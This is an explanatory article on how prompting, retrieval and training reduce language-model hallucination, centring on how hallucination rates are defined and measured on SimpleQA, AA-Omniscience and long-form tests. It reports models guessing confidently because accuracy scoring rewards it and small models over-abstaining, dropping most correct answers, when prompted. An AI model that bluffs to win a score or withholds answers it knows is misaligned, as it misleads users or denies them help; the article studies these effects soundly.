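# How prompting, retrieval and training compare in reducing language model hallucination

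## What is a hallucination, and where do prompting, retrieval and training act on it?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of what came before. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation (post-training). What it can then recall without looking anything up is called parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training sets. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They write fluently even when the content is false, and they usually state false claims as confidently as correct ones. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations.

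Developers have three main ways to reduce hallucination. Prompting changes the instructions or examples in the model's input without changing its weights. Retrieval fetches documents or search results and adds them to the input before or while the model answers. Training changes the weights themselves. Comparing the three requires counting hallucinations, and researchers disagree about what to count.

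### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Researchers disagree mostly about which source that is. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a prompt that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while a researcher working on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that every test has to specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

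When a user supplies a document, the document sets the standard. In one of their examples a news article reports that a company, TechCorp, had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the revenue correctly and then has TechCorp exceeding expectations. That contradicts the article. A summary can also go beyond its article, for instance by adding a new factory that the article never mentions. Such an addition counts as a hallucination even if the factory exists, since nothing in the source supports it. (Liu and colleagues are more lenient: their formal definition covers only false claims and marks unsupported ones as "unknown".)

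When the input contains no document, the model has only its parametric knowledge, and its answer is judged against real-world facts. In another of their examples, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse.

The literature calls these two kinds "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but usage varies. "Intrinsic" usually means that the output contradicts the input. "Extrinsic" originally meant that the source could not confirm the output, but *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), uses it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Two papers that report extrinsic hallucination may therefore be measuring different things. A test of one kind also tells little about the other, which is why *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) pairs a dataset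 of answers based on retrieved documents with three HalluLens tasks that supply no document.

Faithfully repeating a wrong source is a different error from hallucination. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", it has hallucinated, even though Paris is correct. "Mars" would be a faithful answer, and the error would be the fault of whoever supplied the document.

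Bang and colleagues extend this reasoning to training data. They argue that a model whose training ended in 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, because its answer matches what it learned. This position is coherent, but few users or graders can inspect the training data, and most tests of factual recall mark the answer wrong. Under the definition above, the answer is a hallucination because the input contained no document, so the answer is judged against the facts about the world.

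Reasoning errors should also be treated separately. A model that evaluates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50 has all the information it needs in the question but makes a mistake in the calculation. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), lists this case as a hallucination. Separating it is more useful here because the error doesn't come from a missing fact, and retrieving a document wouldn't fix it.

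The line between hallucination and reasoning error can blur. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination, but trace it to a poor fit between model and task, because the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably counted one D, so under the distinction drawn here, DeepSeek-V3's miscount is a reasoning error.

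### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, give the most developed account of why a model states a specific falsehood when it could have answered "I don't know". The account has two parts, one for each stage of training.

The pretraining part starts from a comparison between writing and judging. Suppose someone shows a model a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can serve as a sorter: it assigns a probability to every statement, and those above a certain threshold count as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

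error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses and |E| is the number of plausible errors. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the |V|/|E| term is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their real share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. When both terms are small and a quarter of the mixture is misclassified, the model will produce errors about half the time or more.

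Statements are hard to sort when the facts behind them follow no pattern. Large models rarely misspell, since spelling follows rules, but they can only memorise birthdays, and they can't memorise one that never appeared in the training text. The number of facts that appeared exactly once gives an estimate of how many never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. This leads to the theory's best-known prediction, that if 20% of birthday facts occur just once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Kalai and Vempala had proved a narrower version, without prompts or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

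None of this depends on errors in the training text, but real training text does contain them, and models repeat them, which adds to the hallucination rate.

The theorem covers only pretrained models, and a finished chatbot has gone through post-training, which can break calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that looked answers up in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. One-off facts also don't explain every hallucination. Books and articles usually get many mentions, on web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so the theory gives no reason to expect many invented references. Yet models have been notorious for them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, suggest that neural networks are a poor way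 to store a catalogue.

Models still guess after post-training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstention and the tenth gave at most a little.

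Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect on rankings. In the 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring errors below abstentions and stating the penalty in the question.

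Human raters may add to the pressure. Much post-training rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

The theorem is solid for what it covers. The claim that leaderboards encourage models to keep hallucinating is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct. The 2026 experiments change what finished models read at test time and don't compare training under different scoring rules, so the claim is an inference from how developers choose and tune their models.

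### One obscure birthday, three interventions

In May 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to give the date only if it knew. Over three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai is reasonably well known among computer scientists, but his birthday is the sort of fact that a training corpus might contain once or never.

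An instruction can change whether the model answers, but not reliably, since the prompt already contained one and it failed. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions again, with an instruction never to abstain, its abstentions fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%, so about nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. A developer worried about hallucination would want the opposite instruction, but the result shows how much a hallucination rate can depend on whether the model answers or abstains. The small rise in correct answers also suggests that the model had abstained on some facts it could recall, and that a few of its new guesses were lucky. No instruction of this kind can supply a date that the weights don't contain.

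Retrieval can supply a fact the model lacks. If a search turns up a page with Kalai's date of birth, the model only has to copy the date, and a reader can check it against the page. The answer is now judged by whether it agrees with the page, so a model that misreads the page makes the same kind of error as in the TechCorp example. The search may also find nothing, or find a different Adam Kalai. The model then has to choose between guessing and abstaining, as it did without retrieval, and Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy scoring rewards guessing just as much when a search has failed.

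Training can change either what the model knows or when it abstains. A developer could add the birthday to the training text, but nobody can add every fact a user might want. Training the model to change when it abstains is more general, and there is some evidence of what this training acts on inside the model.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments that followed Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal signals as it answered questions. The researchers found a circuit that is on by default and leads the model to decline for lack of information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" signal, which switches the circuit off, and the model answers. An invented name, Michael Batkin, doesn't activate the signal, and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, the model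 fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other facts about the person. Kalai, whose name appears on many papers, could well be such a case for some models, though no one has traced the signals behind their answers to the birthday question.

Earlier work supports this. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals for recognising an entity in a model that had only been pretrained, and showed that the same signals steer refusals in its chat version. Post-training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, developers could adjust abstention without teaching the model new facts. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

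### Borderline cases

Some techniques fit none of the three definitions neatly. The simplest rule is to look at what the developer changed.

Reasoning effort is a setting on many current models that controls how much reasoning they produce before answering. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language account of the research, reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, especially when it reasons. Raising the setting adds computation at answer time but doesn't change the weights or instructions or bring in documents, so it falls outside the three interventions, and a fair comparison holds it constant. A written instruction to think step by step counts as prompting. Alansari and Luqman instead put both step-by-step prompting and the sampling of several answers in a separate category, "reasoning-based" methods.

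Sampling several answers also uses extra computation. In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The figures below are shares of all questions. The wrong-answer shares were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

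| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with agreement check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Wrong answers fell by about two thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. All four also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

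Checking a draft can be classed in different ways, depending on how it is done. If the prompt tells the model to review its answer before finishing, the check is a prompting intervention. If separate software sends the draft back to the model for another pass, it is extra computation. If either kind of check involves looking up information, it is retrieval augmentation.

Trained prompt vectors are strings of numbers that developers place in front of the model's input, where a written instruction would go. They count as a training intervention because an optimisation procedure adjusts them on example after example, as it would any other parameter. Like prompting, the technique leaves the model's original weights fixed.

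## How is a reduction in hallucination measured?

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain. An intervention changes how many questions have each outcome, and the measured reduction in hallucination depends on which outcomes the denominator includes. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini, without web access, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The hallucination rate fell by 65% when measured over all questions, 29% over the questions each model attempted, and 66% over the questions each model did not answer correctly.

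### Three denominators

Write C, W and A for the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Researchers and companies report three different rates:

- wrong share of all questions = W / (C + W + A)
- wrong share of attempts = W / (C + W)
- wrong share of non-correct responses = W / (W + A)

The share of all questions answered falsely is the chance that someone who asks a question from the set receives a falsehood. The share of attempts that are false is the chance that an answer the model gives is false. The share of non-correct responses that are false excludes the questions the model got right and measures how often, on the rest, it stated a falsehood when it could have abstained.

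Coverage, which is (C + W) / (C + W + A), connects the share of all questions to the share of attempts:

wrong share of all questions = coverage × wrong share of attempts

gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 48% of questions and gets 54.2% of those wrong, so it answers 26% of all questions incorrectly. A developer can lower this error rate by making the model answer less often, making its answers more reliable, or both, and readers can't tell which from the overall rate alone.

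### Points, percentages and odds

There are also several ways to express a change in a rate. Let r₀ be the rate for the baseline and r₁ the rate with the intervention:

- percentage-point reduction = r₀ − r₁
- relative reduction = (r₀ − r₁) / r₀
- odds ratio = [r₁ / (1 − r₁)] ÷ [r₀ / (1 − r₀)]

A relative reduction in hallucination means little without the baseline rate. A 50% reduction prevents one false answer per hundred questions if the baseline is 2%, but thirty if it is 60%.

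An odds ratio below 1 means that the intervention lowered the odds of a hallucination. Researchers often report it because logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces it directly. Counting the answers without a hallucination instead inverts the ratio, a symmetry that relative reductions lack. People misread the odds ratio as the ratio of the two rates. The two are close when rates are low, but at high rates the odds ratio is much further from 1. If the hallucination rate falls from 75% to 26%, the odds ratio is 0.12, which could be mistaken for an 88% reduction when the actual reduction is 65%.

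The SimpleQA example gives nine effect sizes for one pair of models:

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Percentage-point reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75.0% | 26.0% | 49 | 65% | 0.12 |
| Attempts | 75.8% | 54.2% | 22 | 29% | 0.38 |
| Non-correct responses | 98.7% | 33.3% | 65 | 66% | 0.007 |

Much of the fall in wrong answers as a share of all questions comes from coverage, the share of questions attempted, which dropped from 99% to 48%. If o4-mini had also attempted only 48% of questions, abstaining at random, its wrong answers would have fallen from 75% to 36% of all questions without any added knowledge or ability to identify doubtful answers. The share of its attempts that were wrong would have stayed at 75.8%.

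The odds ratio of 0.007, which makes hallucination look almost eliminated, depends almost entirely on how often o4-mini abstained. The published abstention rate of 1% is rounded. A true rate of 0.5% would make the odds ratio about 0.003, and 1.5% would make it about 0.01.

The relative reductions are more robust. The 2026 *Nature* paper gives slightly different shares for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (the name developers see for gpt-5-thinking-mini), but the three relative reductions calculated from those shares, 73%, 28% and 74%, follow the same pattern.

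Accuracy fell by two points, a small loss compared with 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but a hallucination rate reported alone would not show it. A model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero as a share of all questions or of non-correct responses, and its rate among attempted answers would be undefined.

Each denominator reacts differently to the changes that an intervention can cause:

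| Change | Share of all questions | Share of attempts | Share of non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model abstains on questions picked at random | Falls | Stays the same | Falls |
| An abstention becomes a correct answer | Stays the same | Falls | Rises |
| A wrong answer becomes a correct answer | Falls | Falls | Falls, or stays at 100% if the model never abstains |

The rise in the middle row matters for any comparison of methods. If retrieval turns abstentions into correct answers without adding errors, wrong answers make up a larger share of the non-correct responses, and a developer who tracked only that share would conclude that retrieval had increased hallucination.

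### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Many news reports about hallucination quote the share of non-correct responses, because a prominent benchmark, AA-Omniscience, uses it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs the benchmark to test parametric knowledge. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The model receives no documents or tools and is instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

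A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The partially correct grade is for answers that are accurate but lack the required precision, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. With P for the number of these, the benchmark's two main formulas are:

- net score = 100 × (C − W) / (C + P + W + A)
- hallucination rate = W / (P + W + A)

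The net score, which the 2025 paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as correct ones, or if it never answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested.

The table below sets the hallucination rate beside the wrong share of all questions. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published ones.

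| Model | Accuracy | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22%* | −6* |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49%* | −10* |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37%* | 20* |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22%* | 43* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24%* | 43* |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 57%* | 12%* | 67 |

The figures for Haiku and GPT-5 come from Jackson and colleagues, those for GPT-5.5 from bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026), and those for Fable 5 and 5.1 from Artificial Analysis (2026). The Fable 5.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' live results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and are based on a revised question set, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest.

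Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 both answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, but Fable 5 answered four times as many correctly. This makes Fable 5's "hallucination rate" more than twice as high, because the rate divides wrong answers by all the questions a model did not answer correctly, and Fable 5 had fewer of those. Users had more reason to doubt an answer from Haiku, since well over half of its answers were wrong, compared with about a quarter of Fable 5's.

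As of December 2026, Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting leads the live page on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between the two is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, 12%. Since 21% of its responses weren't correct, its hallucination rate, the share of those responses that were wrong answers, is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Even the low end of that range sounds alarming, although the model is the most accurate on the page and answers roughly one question in eight wrongly.

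Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the page, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, which has a tiny fraction of the parameters of the largest models, is next at 8%. A rate of 8% means that the model was wrong on no more than 8% of all questions, but it may still know little. A model that got 5% of the questions right and had a rate of 8% would have given more wrong answers than correct ones.

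Reporters regularly get the denominator of the hallucination rate wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%. Under that definition, the two shares would add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so the model was wrong on about 40% of all questions, which agrees with the article's net score of 13. bb.lv calls GPT-5.5's rate of 86% shockingly high. The rate is high, but it means that GPT-5.5 rarely abstained when it didn't know the answer, and more than half of its responses were correct.

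The measure is useful for showing what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it is a poor summary of how often users meet falsehoods. It can also get worse while the model improves overall. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved by 7 points over Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Opus 5 got more questions right, but it also answered more often when uncertain.

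Some measures can even lower a model's score when it learns a fact. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the company's overall Intelligence Index, with up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for 1 minus the hallucination rate. A model that gets 79 questions in a hundred right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9, earns 7.9 points for accuracy. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of the 21 questions it didn't get right, which earns 2.14 points and brings the total to 10.04. If the model then learns one of the facts on which it had abstained, it earns 8.0 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises to 12 out of 20, which earns only 2.0, so the total falls slightly to 10.00.

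### When a guess pays

In the net score, one wrong answer cancels out one correct answer. This penalty may be too strict for quiz questions and is far too lenient for checking drug doses. The penalty should depend on how the answers will be used, and it determines when a model should guess.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

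p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p > k / (1 + k). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, the test should set k / (1 + k) equal to t. Solving for k gives

k = t / (1 − t)

Kalai and colleagues propose stating this rule in the question itself. Confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9, respectively. (Their 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) A threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy scoring, under which every guess is worth making.

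Stating the threshold also makes the test fairer. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, a model's level of caution will suit some penalties and not others. Kalai and colleagues argue that with an explicit threshold, one model could be the best at every setting because it could adjust its caution. The AA-Omniscience prompt states only that abstaining is better than being wrong, not by how much.

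Artificial Analysis deducts one point for each wrong answer, which implies a confidence threshold of 50%. Fable 5.1 answered about 1.8 more questions per hundred correctly than Fable 5, and about 1.8 more wrongly, so the differences cancel and the two models score level. With a penalty of three points, Fable 5.1 would fall behind by about 3.6 points. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of the scoring might lower the penalty to half a point, which would reduce the threshold to one third and put Fable 5.1 ahead.

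The same arithmetic can test how far a ranking depends on the penalty. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's score per hundred questions is 24 − 75k and gpt-5-thinking-mini's is 22 − 26k. The two are equal when k is about 0.04. Below that, o4-mini, the older model, scores higher, but hardly anyone who uses a model for factual questions would consider a false answer less than one twenty-fifth as bad as a correct answer is good.

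OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing document for that release, reports that the large gpt-5-thinking model answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% wrongly, while the much smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano answered 11% correctly and 31% wrongly. The small model hallucinates less when wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions, but far more when they are counted as a share of the questions attempted (74% against 42%). The small model's score overtakes the large model's only when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 4.9. At that penalty, both scores are so far below zero that a user would do better with a model that never answered.

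### Comparing at equal coverage

A score with a single penalty still combines a model's knowledge with how often it declines to answer. To separate the two, an evaluator can make two systems answer the same share of questions and then compare their errors.

A risk–coverage curve requires a confidence score for each answer, such as the model's own estimate of its chance of being right or the agreement among several sampled answers. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, keeps a portion such as the top half, and treats the rest as abstentions. The share of kept answers that are wrong is the error rate at 50% coverage. Repeating this at every coverage level produces the curve, which plots the error rate among attempted questions against the share of questions attempted. One system is clearly better if its curve lies below the other's throughout. If the curves cross, the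 better choice depends on how much coverage the user needs.

Published results rarely include the scores needed to draw such a curve, but they can still set limits. At 48% coverage, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22 correct and 26 wrong answers per hundred questions. If someone cut o4-mini's answers down to the same coverage, the result would depend on how well the cut separated good answers from bad ones:

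| At 48% coverage, per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, answers dropped at random | 12 | 36 |
| o4-mini, only wrong answers dropped | 24 | 24 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, as measured | 22 | 26 |

GPT-5-mini performs close to how o4-mini would if a perfect filter withheld its wrong answers. This is impressive abstention, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini knows more than o4-mini. The 2026 *Nature* experiment nearly settles that question. When instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers almost exactly as often as o4-mini, which rarely abstained anyway. GPT-5-mini's lower hallucination rate on SimpleQA therefore comes from choosing better when to answer.

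This is still a real improvement for a user. But it matters when comparing methods, because an intervention that improves the choice of when to answer can't help with a question the user must have answered, while one that adds knowledge can.

An evaluator can also make this comparison by asking a model the same questions several times, each time stating a different confidence threshold for answering, such as 50%, 75% or 90%, and recording accuracy and errors at each. Kalai and colleagues call the desired property behavioural calibration. A model with this property should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and be right more often when it does answer. A practical advantage of the test is that the model does not have to state a probability. Whether existing models were behaviourally calibrated was an open question when Kalai and colleagues proposed the test.

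### Long answers

A biography or a market report may contain dozens of factual claims, some true and some false. Kalai and colleagues' theory handles such an answer by counting it as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they add that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. Evaluators use both approaches:

- rate per claim = wrong claims / all factual claims
- rate per response = responses with at least one wrong claim / all responses

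If every claim had the same independent chance q of being wrong, a response with n claims would contain an error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1% per claim, about 10% of ten-claim responses would contain an error, and about 40% of fifty-claim responses. A model can therefore lower the share of its responses that contain an error just by making fewer claims in each.

OpenAI reported both rates when it released GPT-5. It took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. A grading model with web access then looked for major and minor factual errors. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the system card, each GPT-5 model appears beside its predecessor:

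| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, as a share of claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Responses with at least one major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the hallucination rate per claim fell by 8.2 percentage points, or 65%, and the rate per response fell by 17.2 points, or 78%. Both measures fairly describe the same responses, so a company could quote the per-response rate to show a larger improvement, while a critic could quote the per-claim rate.

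The two rates also count different errors, since the rate per claim includes minor errors and the rate per response includes only major ones. Under the independence formula, the drop in errors per claim should have produced a relative reduction of about 58% per response, which is smaller than the one observed. The difference suggests either that major errors fell more steeply than minor ones or that the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer responses. OpenAI's published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

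Summaries tend to omit the bottom row of the table, which gives the number of correct claims per response. A model could eliminate its errors by replying with a single safe sentence, so a lower error rate needs to be read alongside a measure of how much correct content remains. For gpt-5-thinking the loss is modest, from 7.7 correct claims per response to 7.2. Dividing the number of correct claims by the share of claims that were correct gives a rough total, and subtracting the correct claims from that total gives the number of wrong ones, which fell from about 1.1 per response to 0.3. The model therefore lost about 0.5 correct claims per response while avoiding about 0.8 wrong ones.

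The step from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main looks less favourable. Wrong claims fell from about 1.0 to 0.6 per response and correct ones from 6.8 to 5.9, so more than two correct claims were lost for each wrong one avoided. A shorter answer may be better, but a raw count doesn't show whether the missing claims were useful or padding. To find out, an evaluator would have to decide in advance which facts a good answer should contain and check how many of them appear.

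The grader also adds some uncertainty. When people checked the claims independently, they agreed with OpenAI's grading model on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. This suggests it is strict enough, but the exact rates are still somewhat uncertain. Grading errors matter more when hallucination is rare. On LongFact and FActScore, two public sets of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, the lowest rates in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* are between 0.6% and 1.0% of claims. If a grader wrongly flagged one in a hundred correct claims, a model that made no errors would still have a measured hallucination rate of about 1%.

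The measured reduction also depends on the prompts. On LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, a relative reduction of more than 80%. On SimpleQA without the web, the share of questions answered incorrectly fell only from 46% to 40%, a relative reduction of 13%. Figures from a single document therefore put the reduction from o3 to gpt-5-thinking at 13%, 65%, 78% or more than 80%, before accounting for statistical uncertainty.

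Some newer tests combine hallucination and missing content in one score. In the version of a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, a model drafts legal documents and a panel of three judges compares each one with a list of requirements. A judge's vote counts only if the document meets every requirement, and a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. Leaving out a doubtful but necessary point is therefore penalized as heavily as inventing one. Because a low score doesn't show which kind of failure caused it, comparing methods with such a test would also require separate figures for the hallucination rate and the share of requirements met.

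## How much do instructions in the prompt help?

Instructions can remove most of a model's wrong answers, but recent tests suggest that they do so mainly by making the model answer less often. The cost is the correct answers that disappear along with the wrong ones, and many tests don't count those. Developers use five main kinds of instruction against hallucination:

- Permission to abstain tells the model that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. It could work by countering the habit of guessing that accuracy scoring encourages.
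- A stated confidence threshold tells the model how sure it must be before answering. This requires the model to estimate its chance of being right and then apply the threshold to that estimate.
- "Use only the supplied text" steers the model away from its parametric knowledge and towards a document.
- Step-by-step reasoning makes the model write out intermediate steps, which may bring up relevant facts or expose a contradiction before it commits to an answer.
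- Drafting followed by self-checking makes the model question its own answer. It can help if the model recalls a fact better when asked about it directly than in the middle of a long answer.

Permission to abstain may also help a model act on information it already has. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't.

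### Permission to abstain

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, and several larger ones. The 500 short questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia set, and PopQA, which covers subjects from the famous to the obscure. Some prompts contained Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, which tells the model to abstain if its chance of being correct is below a threshold and gives partial credit for abstaining. Some contained a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained:

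| Model | Neither | Line only | 50% rule | 90% rule | 50% rule and line | 90% rule and line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 small versions | 4 | 54 | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9 | 57 | 66 | 66 | 79 | 80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 42 | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |

One short line therefore had a far larger effect on the small models than the scoring rule did. It eliminated nearly all their errors, but also about five in six of their correct answers. When the prompt told them never to abstain, they got about 47 questions in a hundred right. With the line and a 75% threshold, they gave about 8 correct answers and 1 wrong one per hundred. (These counts are calculated from Moon's published scores.)

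The models abstained selectively, since 84% of the answers they still gave were right. But they were much more cautious than a 50% threshold required. Moon also had separate software apply that threshold to each model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, after adjusting the estimates with graded answers from the same question set. The models then gave about 33 correct and 13 wrong answers per hundred, compared with 6 and 1 with the prompt. This advantage depended on having graded answers from the same question set. When Moon adjusted the estimates on TriviaQA and tested them on PopQA, the software did no better than the prompt at 50% and clearly worse at 75%.

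Instructions that make a model abstain more can look perfect on a test that doesn't measure how many correct answers are lost. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's abstentions from zero to all 100 questions in a stress test. Abstaining was the right response to every question, so a program that always abstained would also have scored 100%.

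*AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of situations in which a model should decline to answer, offers more encouraging results. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) raised abstention without significantly lowering precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted. But the benchmark focuses on unanswerable questions. Moon's questions all had answers, so they are a better guide to how many known facts a cautious prompt suppresses.

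Older work found that the benefit depends on the model. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) combined strict abstention clauses with step-by-step reasoning and improved both abstention and overall performance, though smaller models gained less. Moon's small models abstained too readily when given permission, whereas the usual problem is that models abstain too rarely.

### Confidence thresholds

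Moon's small models didn't abstain more as the stated threshold rose. Raising it from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by less than one percentage point when the prompt included the "I abstain" line, and lowered it by 5.5 points when the prompt didn't. Some versions also declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which no fixed level of confidence could explain. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of a version's questions.

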